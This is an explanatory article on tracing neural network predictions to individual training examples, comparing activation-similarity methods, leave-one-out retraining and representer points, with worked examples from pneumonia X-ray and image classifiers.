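# Tracing Neural Network Predictions to Individual Training Examples, from Activation Comparison to Influence Estimates

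## What it means for a training example to influence a prediction

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's predictions depend on particular examples in its training data. Researchers use it to find wrong labels, explain individual errors, detect data planted by an attacker, and decide what a person's data is worth. Statisticians studied a version of this problem for linear regression decades ago, when they looked for the single data point whose deletion would move the fitted line the most. One of the earliest methods for neural networks, from 1999, compares the network's internal activity on a new case with its activity on every training case. Most later methods estimate what would have changed if a training example had been missing.

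### Networks, training and the query

A network that takes in a chest X-ray and outputs the probability that the patient has pneumonia consists of layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with the numbers it receives. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. A scan therefore becomes a series of activation vectors, one per layer, and the last layer converts the final vector into a probability. The weights in these sums are the network's parameters. A small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions.

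Training sets the parameters. It needs a collection of scans with labels, and a loss, which is a number for how badly an output fits a label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. If the network gives a scan a 90% probability of pneumonia, the loss is 0.11 when the label reads "pneumonia" and 2.30 when it reads "healthy". The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent starts from random parameters $\theta_0$, draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients into a vector $g_t$, and takes a small step in the opposite direction:

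$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The number $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

Suppose one training scan shows pneumonia but a clerk labelled it "healthy". Whenever that scan appears in a batch, its gradient moves the parameters towards giving it a lower probability of pneumonia. The model uses the same parameters for every scan, so the update also changes its output on other scans and tends to lower the pneumonia probability for those that resemble the mislabelled one.

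Months later a new patient with pneumonia comes in, and the network outputs a probability of only 30%. That X-ray and that output together form the query, which is what we want to explain. Measuring influence also requires a single number to represent the output, such as the probability, the loss, or the logit (the raw score the last layer gives a class before it is converted to a probability). This choice can change the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, ranked training images of clothing by their effect on a query, and the ranking by effect on the loss differed markedly from the ranking by effect on the logit.

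Doctors may be more familiar with heat maps, which explain a prediction by highlighting the parts of an X-ray on which the output depends. A heat map is made by varying the input to a fixed network, for example by covering the lower left lung to see whether the probability changes. Tracing to training data instead keeps the input fixed and examines how the training examples shaped the network. The two methods can complement each other. A heat map might highlight a metal marker in the corner of the film, but only the training set could reveal that most scans with such a marker came from a clinic full of healthy patients.

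### Similarity, sensitivity and removal

A hospital engineer who wants to know which training scans lie behind the 30% could mean three different things.

One is similarity, meaning how closely the network's representation of a training scan matches its representation of the new one. The engineer runs every training scan through the finished network, records the activation vector at some layer, and lists the scans whose vectors lie closest to the query's. This is activation comparison, and recent papers call the score RepSim. It requires no retraining and no gradients. The comparison itself doesn't use labels, so the mislabelled scan gets the same score as it would with the right label. Li and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring labels on a set of 45,000 small photographs, a fifth of them mislabelled. At picking out the wrong labels, similarity scored 0.216, against 0.198 for a random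 order and 0.602 for the best method that used gradients. Activation comparison wasn't designed for that task, and some of its users make no causal claims for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds such retrieval into a language model, states that the method reports similarity in the model's own representation and makes no claim about influence.

The engineer could instead mean sensitivity: if this scan had counted for slightly less in training, how would the output on the query have moved? The training loss is an average in which each of $N$ examples has weight $1/N$. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the loss with a little of example $k$ taken away as

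$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the example has its full weight, and at $\varepsilon = 1/N$ it is gone. Sensitivity is the rate at which the query's output changes at $\varepsilon = 0$. Influence functions estimate it from gradients and curvature at the finished model.

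The engineer could instead be asking what the network would have output if the scan had never been in the training set. Removal is the far end of the same path, at $\varepsilon = 1/N$. Multiplying the sensitivity by $1/N$ would give the exact effect of removal if the output changed linearly along the path, but it generally doesn't.

Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them can give a different order from ranking them by sensitivity to added weight, even when both effects are computed accurately. Li and colleagues found this with logistic regression, a simple model whose loss (in the version they used) has a single lowest point, which made accurate computation possible. They also found that sensitivity covers more than one quantity. The effect of a single extra gradient step on an example was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of changing its weight by a tiny amount and then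 optimising all the way to the new lowest point. So two methods that rank the same scans differently may both be accurate but measure different things, and a fair test of a method has to use the quantity it is meant to estimate.

### Leave-one-out retraining

Removal has the most direct test. Delete one example, train again by the same procedure, and compare the two networks on the query. With $f(q;\theta)$ for the output on query $q$, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters that result from training without example $i$, the leave-one-out influence is

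$$I_i(q) = f(q;\theta_{-i}) - f(q;\theta)$$

If the original network gives the new patient a 30% probability of pneumonia and the network trained without the mislabelled scan gives 34%, the influence is +4 percentage points, meaning that including the scan lowered the probability. Some authors subtract in the other order or use the loss as the output, so signs vary between papers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the procedure to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression. Examples that improve a prediction are called proponents, and examples that make it worse are called opponents.

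The procedure works for any kind of model and is easy to explain to a patient or a judge, but it requires many training runs. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, give the example of 1,000 patients whose records train a small network to predict heart disease. Scoring every patient takes 1,001 training runs, one with everybody and one without each person in turn, which is feasible if the network trains in a minute. With a million X-rays, it takes a million runs after the original. At an hour per run, that is 114 years on one machine. The runs are independent, so many machines can share them, and anyone who stores all million resulting networks can score later queries without further training.

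Researchers who do retrain therefore work on a smaller scale. The appendix to *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient influence estimates, describes leave-one-out retraining for GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on just 1,024 passages of text. The experimenters removed 50 randomly chosen passages, one at a time, and measured the effect of each removal. They repeated everything 50 times with different random choices in training, for a total of 2,550 runs. Covering all 1,024 passages would have taken 51,250 runs.

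### Why one retraining is not enough

The 50 repetitions were needed because retraining on the same data can give a different prediction. Suppose the hospital's engineers retrain without the mislabelled scan and the probability goes from 30% to 34%. They then retrain on the original data, including the scan, and get 37%. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, and either can lead gradient descent to a different end point. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists other sources of randomness, including dropout (switching off random units during training) and the rounding of numbers in the hardware. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the data as determining a probability distribution over networks, from which each training run is one random draw.

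A single leave-one-out comparison therefore combines the effect of the example with the random variation between two training runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this variation by training on many random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 runs per half. For an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to which half of the data was used. For two language models that started from pretrained parameters, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Deleting one picture changes the training set far less than swapping half of it, so the ratio for a single picture is probably much higher than 3.43.

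In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the leave-one-out effect differed from zero for every pair of a training image and a test image. They used very small training sets, of 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, which gave each example an unusually good chance of having an effect. They reported the average p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. For digits, the average was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied and 0.331 when the starting parameters varied. For photographs, the corresponding averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Pairs with an effect well above the noise were rare. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) had already found that leave-one-out scores computed from different starting parameters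 hardly agree, with average correlations below 0.05.

Averaging over many runs reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Pairing the runs also helps. In the GPT2-small experiment, the run without a passage used the same starting parameters and the same batches as the run with it, so chance contributed less to the difference between them.

Averaging over runs also changes what the number describes, because the average is a property of the data and the training procedure. The hospital uses one particular network, and a patient may well care only about that one. The average can also miss changes in how much runs differ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to a small set of points and found one whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly, so it has little influence by the usual measure. But removing it also made predictions vary far more between runs,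 which made the result of any one run much harder to predict.

### Redundant examples

A leave-one-out score can be near zero because of noise, but also because the training set contains another copy of the example. Suppose the clerk uploaded the mislabelled scan twice. If the engineers delete either copy, the remaining one still supplies the same gradient, and the new patient's probability may hardly change. Each copy then scores close to zero, although deleting both might have corrected the prediction.

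Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work this out for a model in which the training set falls into groups of interchangeable examples and one member of a group is enough for the network to handle the whole group. They define the value of example $i$ relative to a set $S$ of other examples, as the drop in error from adding it:

$$g_i(S) = R(S) - R(S \cup \{i\})$$

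Here $R(S)$ is the error after training on $S$. The value is the full error from getting the example's group wrong if $S$ contains nothing from that group, and zero if $S$ already contains a member. Leave-one-out retraining takes $S$ to be everything else in the training set, so if every group has two or more members, every example scores zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same effect with points in several clusters. Deleting a point from a larger cluster leaves the boundary between the classes in place, and only the one isolated point scores above zero.

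Real networks don't fit this example exactly, as Bai and Zhi acknowledge. A second copy doubles the scan's weight in the loss, so deleting one copy will usually change something. Still, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, in practice, removing a group of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. Ghorbani and Zou used leave-one-out scores to look for mislabelled examples in three datasets, with a different model for each. The scores worked reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the other two models they were about as good as checking examples at random. Redundancy and noise may both have contributed to this result.

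Activation comparison treats the duplicate scans differently. Identical inputs produce identical activations, so if one copy is close to the query, both appear at the top of the list. This helps an engineer find the clerk's error, but it doesn't measure how the pair affected the prediction. Measuring that requires removing both copies at once, and a training set of a million scans contains about 500 billion pairs.

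## Explaining a prediction by comparing activations with the training set

Activation comparison avoids all of this retraining. One of its first applications was to a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

### The pneumonia network of 1999

In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a network that estimated whether a patient with pneumonia would die. They proposed explaining each estimate by showing the doctor the most similar patients in the training set. According to Keane and Kenny's (2019) survey of this line of work, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the program compared activations in the network's hidden layer, which is between the input and the output, and selected the training patients at the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the new patient.

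The network computes the hidden layer's activations from a patient's medical record on the way to its estimate, so measurements it learned to ignore have little effect on the distance between two patients' activations. Comparing the records directly would be simpler, but that distance would also include differences that have no bearing on survival, and two patients can differ in a dozen such measurements.

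Caruana and colleagues thought the method suited medicine because clinical training makes doctors good at interpreting cases. Lipton (2016) likewise notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that doctors often cite case studies to support a treatment plan. He also describes a later model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A list of similar patients might have helped a doctor notice this, because the nearest cases to a new patient with asthma would probably have included asthmatics who survived, and their notes would have recorded the treatment.

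We don't know whether doctors would have used the cases this way. Keane and Kenny report that the 1999 paper discussed how to present the cases but included no detailed results or user trials. Caruana returned to the subject in *Case-Based Explanation for Artificial Neural Nets* (2000).

### The algorithm and its choices

Let $h(x)$ be the vector of activations that input $x$ produces at a chosen layer of the finished network. The distance from the query $q$ to training example $x_i$ is

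$$d_i = \lVert h(x_i) - h(q) \rVert$$

and the program shows the $k$ examples with the smallest distances, usually with their labels. Computing the training vectors takes one pass through the network per example and never needs repeating. For a million X-rays and a layer of 512 units, the stored vectors fill about 2 gigabytes. Each new query then costs one more pass and a search.

Someone has to choose the layer, the distance measure and $k$, and each choice can change which examples come out on top.

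Early layers of an image network respond to simple shapes and colours, and later layers combine these into parts of objects. Neighbours at an early layer may therefore share little more than brightness or texture, while neighbours at the last hidden layer tend to belong to the same class. The last hidden layer is a common choice because the output depends on it directly. By that layer, however, the network may have discarded details that made no difference to the prediction but that a doctor would care about, such as which lung is affected.

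The distance measure matters even with two units. Suppose the query's activations are $(1, 1)$, and two training examples have activations $A = (1.2, 0.8)$ and $B = (3, 3)$. The Euclidean distances are

$$\lVert A - q \rVert = \sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28, \qquad \lVert B - q \rVert = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$$

so $A$ is much closer. Cosine similarity, the other common measure, compares only the directions of the vectors:

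$$\cos(A, q) = \frac{1.2 + 0.8}{\sqrt{2.08}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.98, \qquad \cos(B, q) = \frac{3 + 3}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{2}} = 1.00$$

Now $B$ is the better match, because its activations are in the same proportion as the query's, though three times as large. The right choice depends on whether the size of the activations is meaningful. A doctor would want $A$ if large activations come from severe disease in the scan, but $B$ may be the better case if they come only from high contrast in the film.

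The number of neighbours to show is partly a presentation choice. A single case is quick to read but may be unrepresentative, and showing ten can reveal that the labels around the query are mixed. The procedure always returns the requested number of cases, even if the image submitted to the pneumonia network is a photograph of a cat. A careful display would therefore include the distances, so that the doctor can tell when even the nearest case is far from the query.

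### Weighting the input features instead

Shin and Park published another way to find explanatory cases in the same year as Caruana's paper. They compared input features rather than activations, but used the network to decide how much each feature should count. In their survey, Keane and Kenny treat the two methods as parallel discoveries. Both belong to case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones.

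Their best-known weight is sensitivity. Set feature $f$ to zero in a training example, see how far the network's prediction $P$ moves, and average over the training set:

$$w_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left| P(x_n) - P\big(x_n^{(f=0)}\big)\right|$$

The weights then go into an ordinary distance between records:

$$d(x, q) = \sqrt{\sum_f w_f\,(x_f - q_f)^2}$$

If removing a patient's age changes the predicted risk by 20 percentage points on average and removing the blood type changes it by 1, then a squared difference in age counts twenty times as much as an equal squared difference in blood type. The Korean group first applied this method to semiconductor manufacturing data and later to standard test datasets. Of the four weighting schemes they compared, sensitivity was one of the two that seemed to perform best, though the order varied between datasets.

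A single set of feature weights can't be right for every case, because a feature's importance may depend on the values of the others. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, show this with a network that predicts blood alcohol. Body weight matters a good deal after ten drinks but not at all if someone hasn't drunk anything.

Nugent and Cunningham calculated new feature weights for each query. Their program made many slightly altered copies of the query, changing one feature at a time, and obtained the network's prediction for each copy. It fitted a linear regression to these predictions, in which copies closer to the query counted more. It then used the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight when searching for similar training cases. The program needs only the network's outputs and the training data, so it works with any kind of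 model.

One query was a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, with lunch. The network predicted a blood-alcohol reading of 26 for him. The program retrieved a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes, also with lunch, and whose reading was 21. It added a short explanation that the longer duration and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's reading. For a query with no alcohol, the program identified the amount as the only feature that mattered.

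The nearest case may be less persuasive than one that lies between the query and the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. Nugent and Cunningham cite 2004 work by Doyle and colleagues, who preferred such cases. Suppose a program predicts that a driver who had eight drinks is over the limit. A similar driver who was over the limit after eight and a half drinks is a close match, but one who was over the limit after seven is a more convincing example.

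The Irish researchers also tested their explanations on people. According to Nugent and Cunningham, a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey supported the view that people find cases more convincing than rules in some domains. Such tests were rare; Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found fewer than five with adequate user testing. Even a good user test of this kind provides limited evidence about the network, because an explanation can convince people without accurately describing how the network made its prediction. Lipton warns that designing explanations to satisfy users may produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

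### From hidden layers to deep networks

Matches on weighted input features are easier to understand than matches on activations. A doctor can see that two patients match on age and blood pressure, but learns nothing from a match on the activation of hidden unit 37. Keane and Kenny suggest that this may be why few researchers followed Caruana's approach at first.

The advantage largely disappears with images, because the features are pixels. The same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next, so weighting it helps little. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published the network that made deep learning the standard method for recognising objects in ImageNet photographs. To illustrate what it had learned, they showed several test images alongside the training images with the closest activation vectors in the last hidden layer. For a picture of an elephant, these showed other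 elephants in quite different poses, which a comparison of pixels would probably have missed.

In 2016, Lipton listed this procedure, which he calls explanation by example, among the main ways of interpreting a model after training, and credited it to Caruana. He classes it as post-hoc, meaning it gives useful information about a prediction without necessarily showing how the model computed it. The practical benefit is that nobody has to replace an accurate network with a simpler one to get an explanation.

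Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, extended the comparison from one layer to all of them and used it to judge whether a prediction deserves trust. For each layer $\lambda$, their program finds the $k$ training examples closest to the query. It then counts, over all the layers, the neighbours whose label $y_i$ differs from a candidate class $c$:

$$\alpha(q, c) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(q) : y_i \neq c \,\}\big|$$

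where $\Omega_\lambda(q)$ is the set of neighbours at layer $\lambda$. A high count means that the training data give the class little support. To put the count on a usable scale, the program compares it with the counts for labelled examples held back from training. The credibility of a prediction is the share of those examples whose counts, for their correct labels, are at least as high.

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a three-layer network calls it a school bus. Of the image's five neighbours at each layer, all are pandas at the first, three are pandas and two are buses at the second, and all are buses at the third. The count against "bus" is therefore 8 out of 15. If only 2% of the held-back examples have a count that high, the credibility is 2%, even though the network may report near certainty. Papernot and McDaniel argue that some layer has to move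 such an image from the right class to the wrong one, so a change in the neighbours' labels between layers is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

They report credibility below 10% for images they had rotated or otherwise transformed and for images of classes absent from the training set. The ordinary network's confidence on such images was between 20% and 50%. This is good evidence that distance from the training data helps identify inputs the network can't handle, but not that particular neighbours caused a prediction.

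Deep k-Nearest Neighbors makes its final prediction from the labels of neighbouring training examples, so changing one of those labels in the lookup table can change the prediction. This changes the vote but leaves the network's parameters the same, and the vote can't be used to determine how those parameters would have differed if the network had been trained without that example.

### Checking neighbours against the network's predictions

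Neighbours that explain a prediction should at least belong to the class that the network predicted. Kenny and Keane (2019) tested this in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. In a twin system, a network makes the prediction, and a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data supplies the explanation. Their agreement score is the share of test cases in which the search and the network give the same class. To get a clean comparison, they first removed the training cases that the network misclassified.

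For handwritten digits, the training image with the closest activations came from the network's predicted class 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for small pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate ranged from 70.5% to 81.1%, depending on the network. At the lowest rate, nearly three in ten explanations would have shown the user an image from a class the network hadn't predicted.

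Kenny and Keane proposed comparing contributions instead. When one layer of weights connects the activations to the output, the contribution of unit $j$ is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class:

$$c_j = w_j\,h_j$$

When more layers separated the units from the output, they estimated each unit's contribution with DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output. Plain activation distance counts a very active unit in full, even if the output gives it so little weight that it contributes almost nothing.

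Take the query $(1, 1)$ and the example $A = (1.2, 0.8)$ again, and add a training example $C = (1.5, 1)$. The activations of $A$ are closer to the query's, at a distance of 0.28 against 0.50 for $C$. Now suppose the weights for the predicted class are 1 and 10. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of $(1, 10)$ for the query, $(1.2, 8)$ for $A$ and $(1.5, 10)$ for $C$. By contributions, $C$ is closer, at 0.50 against 2.01 for $A$, because $A$ differs from the query on the second unit, which has the larger weight.

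Two networks that behave identically can give different nearest neighbours when examples are compared by plain activation distance. Most image networks use units that output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. If we multiply everything going into the second unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network gives exactly the same output for every input. But the activations above become $(1, 10)$, $(1.2, 8)$ and $(1.5, 10)$, and the closest example by Euclidean distance switches from $A$ to $C$. The contributions don't change, because the factors of 10 cancel.

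Contributions raised the agreement to between 98.4% and 100% on all the image tests. They also gave the highest agreement on seven tabular datasets, where the best version averaged 99.0%. On these datasets, the Korean sensitivity weights averaged 94.4%, local linear weights in the style of Nugent and Cunningham 93.3%, and an unweighted search 91.1%. Some of the gain may come from how Kenny and Keane calculated contributions. They calculated each case's contributions for the class the network had predicted, so cases with different predictions used different output weights, which would tend to increase the distance between them.

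Agreement is also an easy requirement to meet, because any training image of a cat agrees with a prediction of "cat", whether or not it affected that prediction.

### Retrieval from eleven billion passages

Language models have far larger training sets than the image networks in these experiments, so an exact search requires a lot of computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a system that Guide Labs built in 2026 for its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. The company split the training text into about 11 billion passages and stored a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. At full precision, the vectors would take up about 45 terabytes.

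The developers compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and sorted the vectors into groups, so that a search examines only a few groups. They also scaled every vector to the same length, which makes the search equivalent to ranking by cosine similarity. The index takes up 808 gigabytes on disk. When they searched for 1,000 passages already in the index, 96.8% of them appeared among their own top ten results. This test shows that the compression does little harm to the search, but it doesn't measure whether the other nine results are useful.

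Guide Labs claim only that this retrieval finds similar training passages, and even that claim needs qualifying. The stored vectors come from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate and much smaller text encoder that the developers had already used to label the training text by topic. Reusing these vectors saved another pass over the whole corpus, but they reflect how that encoder represents a passage, which may differ from how Steerling represents it. Caruana's procedure used the hidden layer of the network that made the prediction, so its comparisons reflected that network's own representations.

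### Why closeness does not establish influence

The distance $d_i$ depends only on the finished network, the query and the input of example $i$, so it does not reflect how training on that example changed the network, or whether the network trained on it at all. An engineer at the hospital could compute the distance for a scan that arrived last week, long after training ended, and that scan might be the closest of all even though it had no influence on the network.

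A training example with activations close to those of the input may have had little effect on the prediction. If the network already gave a scan nearly the right output whenever it came up in a batch, the gradient was small and the scan hardly changed the parameters. A close scan may also have had little effect if the training set contains many near-copies of it.

Examples far from the query can also strongly affect the prediction. The network's early layers learned from the whole training set to recognise ribs, film edges and the outline of the heart. Scans of healthy patients may have taught the network to ignore a shadow that would otherwise have distorted its prediction for the query. At the last hidden layer, those scans could be far from that of a patient with pneumonia, so they would never appear in the list.

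Training can even move an influential example away from the query. If the network trains long enough to memorise the clerk's wrong label, "healthy", it must produce a low probability of pneumonia for the mislabelled scan, and it can do so by giving the scan activations like those of healthy patients. By the end of training, the scan's activation vector may be far from that of the new patient whose prediction the scan harmed.

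A training example's similarity to a query doesn't show that the example caused the prediction. Kenny and Keane show a handwritten 6 that their network read as a 0, together with its three nearest training images, which are labeled 0 but look rather like a 6. In their survey, they attribute the error to the query's resemblance to these images. They may well be right, but they didn't retrain the network without the three images, and it might have made the same error anyway.

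Similar activations may still indicate influence, because an update on one scan tends to change the output most for scans that activate the same units. The size of the change also depends on how wrong the network was about the first scan, which is why a later method, representer points, multiplies similarity by training error. Similarity alone is a reasonable guess at influence, but checking it requires changing the training data.

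### Changing the labels of similar examples

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, made one such check to find out whether a prediction about a person, such as whether they are a good credit risk, depends on a few training labels that might be biased. Their program ranks the training examples, reverses the labels at the top of the ranking, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction changes.

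Half of the ranking comes from activation comparison in a simplified form. The program records only whether each hidden unit is on (above zero) or off, and measures the share of the $d$ units on which two inputs match:

$$\text{Sim}(q, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\{b_j(q) \neq b_j(x)\}$$

Here $b_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two values differ. In practice, Kim and colleagues give the last hidden layer full weight, the layer before it half, and so on.

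They justify this with a property of networks whose units output either zero or their sum. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the computation is multiplication and addition, so the network acts as a single linear function. Two inputs with identical on-off patterns go through the same linear function, and inputs with similar patterns probably go through similar ones. But the simplification also discards a lot of information. In the two-unit example, the query, $A$ and $B$ all have both units on, so $A$ and $B$ tie with a perfect score.

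The other half of the ranking comes from a linear regression fitted to the training data. An exact formula gives each training label's contribution to the regression's prediction, and the program uses this as a rough guide to the label's contribution to the network's prediction.

On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues could also try reversing every eligible label, one at a time, to find the people whose prediction changed after a single reversal. They then counted how many of these people they could identify with each ranking by trying only about a tenth of the eligible labels.

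| Dataset | People for whom one label is enough | On-off similarity alone | Regression alone | Both combined | Distance between input features | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| German credit | 38 | 34 | 38 | 38 | 15 | 17 |

On-off similarity found 50 of the 65 people, compared with 31 for a random order and 28 for distance between the input features. In these networks, then, a prediction was more likely to depend on the labels of examples with similar activation patterns than on those of other examples. The regression found 59 without using the network's internals. Unlike the similarity score, it estimates how changing a label would affect a fitted model.

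The experiment is a limited test of influence. The largest of the three networks had only 64 hidden units. The eligible labels were already restricted, for example to people in the same protected group as the person in question, so the rankings started from a favourable pool. Kim and colleagues also fixed the random seed, and a prediction that flips under one seed might not flip under another. Reversing a label also differs from removing an example. It is often a stronger change, because the example stays in the training set and pulls the prediction the other way.

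## Weighting activation similarity by training error

Activation comparison ignores how wrong the network was about each training example. In the last layer, similarity and error combine by simple multiplication.

### The gradient of the last layer

Let $h$ be the activation vector of the last hidden layer and $W$ the matrix of output weights, with one row per class. The network computes the logits $z = Wh$ and turns them into probabilities $p$ with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Write the label as a vector $y$, with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. With the negative-logarithm loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is

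$$e = p - y$$

We can call this the output error. If the network gives a 30% probability of pneumonia to a scan labelled "pneumonia", the error is $-0.7$ for pneumonia and $+0.7$ for healthy. Each weight $W_{jk}$ multiplies activation $h_k$ on its way to logit $j$, so its gradient is $e_j h_k$. The dot product of the gradients of training example $i$ and query $q$ is therefore

$$\sum_{j,k} e_{ij}\,h_{ik}\,e_{qj}\,h_{qk} = (e_i \cdot e_q)\,(h_i \cdot h_q)$$

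The similarity of the two gradients is the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the activations. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same factorisation for any fully connected layer because it saves arithmetic. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it reduces the number of multiplications from about two million to about three thousand.

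The factorisation also gives the effect of a single training step. A gradient step on example $i$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, e_i h_i^\top$, so if only the last layer moves, the query's logits change by exactly

$$\Delta z_q = -\eta\, e_i\,(h_i \cdot h_q)$$

In most image networks the activations are never negative, so neither is $h_i \cdot h_q$. The error alone then determines whether the step raises or lowers a class's score.

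### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, extended this from one step to the whole last layer. Their method needs two conditions. The training loss must include an L2 penalty, $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$, which pulls the output weights towards zero, and training must have reached a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

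$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i h_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i h_i^\top$$

Multiplying by the query's activations gives its logits as a sum over the training set:

$$z_q = W h_q = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(h_i \cdot h_q), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{e_i}{2\lambda N}$$

Each term is the contribution of one training example, and the examples with the largest contributions are the representer points. The decomposition is possible because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and at the stationary point the examples' errors must balance that pull. An example the network fits perfectly has zero error and contributes nothing.

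Suppose the query's activations are $(1, 1)$. Scan $A$ has the same activations, and the network gives its label a probability of 99%, so the error has size 0.01. Scan $B$ has activations $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the network gives its label only 20%, an error of 0.8. Activation comparison would put $A$ first by either distance or cosine. The products of error and similarity are

$$A:\; 0.01 \times (1 + 1) = 0.02, \qquad B:\; 0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.56$$

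Both get divided by the same $2\lambda N$, so $B$ contributes 28 times as much as $A$.

The label determines the sign of a contribution. For the pneumonia logit, a scan labelled "pneumonia" has a negative error and so a positive coefficient, while a scan labelled "healthy" has a positive error and so a negative coefficient. If $B$ is the clerk's mislabelled scan, it lowers the new patient's pneumonia score. Yeh and colleagues call the two kinds of example excitatory and inhibitory. Pruthi and colleagues point out that these aren't quite the same as proponents and opponents, because the decomposition explains a class's score and not the loss. For example, if a network mistakes an antelope for a deer, a training picture that raised the "deer" score is excitatory for the prediction even though it made the prediction worse.

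The labels determine the signs, so when activations can't be negative, the excitatory examples for a class always have that class's label. The requirement that labels match is therefore again easy to meet.

Few networks have a penalised last layer at an exact stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues freeze an existing network's earlier layers and retrain the last one with the penalty, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels. Each training example's coefficient then measures the remaining gap between the two networks on that example, and a wrong label affects it only to the extent that the original network had learned that label. On CIFAR-10 the procedure took less than a minute, and the sum of the examples' contributions reproduced the original network's outputs with a correlation of almost 1. This confirms the arithmetic but not the individual contributions,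 because any set with the same total would give the same correlation.

Once the last layer was ready, the method took 0.1 seconds on average to score the full CIFAR-10 training set for one query, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

In their most interesting case, the network misclassified 15 of 181 test pictures of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training pictures were among the most inhibitory. Those pictures contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the scene, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when a larger animal was present. The explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by correcting the four labels and retraining, but they don't report doing so.

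### Contribution is different from removal

A representer value doesn't say how much the score would change without the example, because removing one example changes the errors of all the others. Take a model with a single weight $w$ and two identical training examples, each with activation 1 and target 1. Let the loss on each be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so that the error is $w - 1$, and let $2\lambda N = 0.2$. At the stationary point

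$$2(w - 1) + 0.2\,w = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.91$$

and each copy contributes 0.45 to the output. If we delete one copy and leave the strength of the penalty unchanged, the condition becomes $(w - 1) + 0.2w = 0$, which gives $w \approx 0.83$. The output falls by only 0.08, because the remaining copy's error grows until it does nearly all the work. So representer points share the credit between duplicates, whereas leave-one-out retraining gives each almost none.

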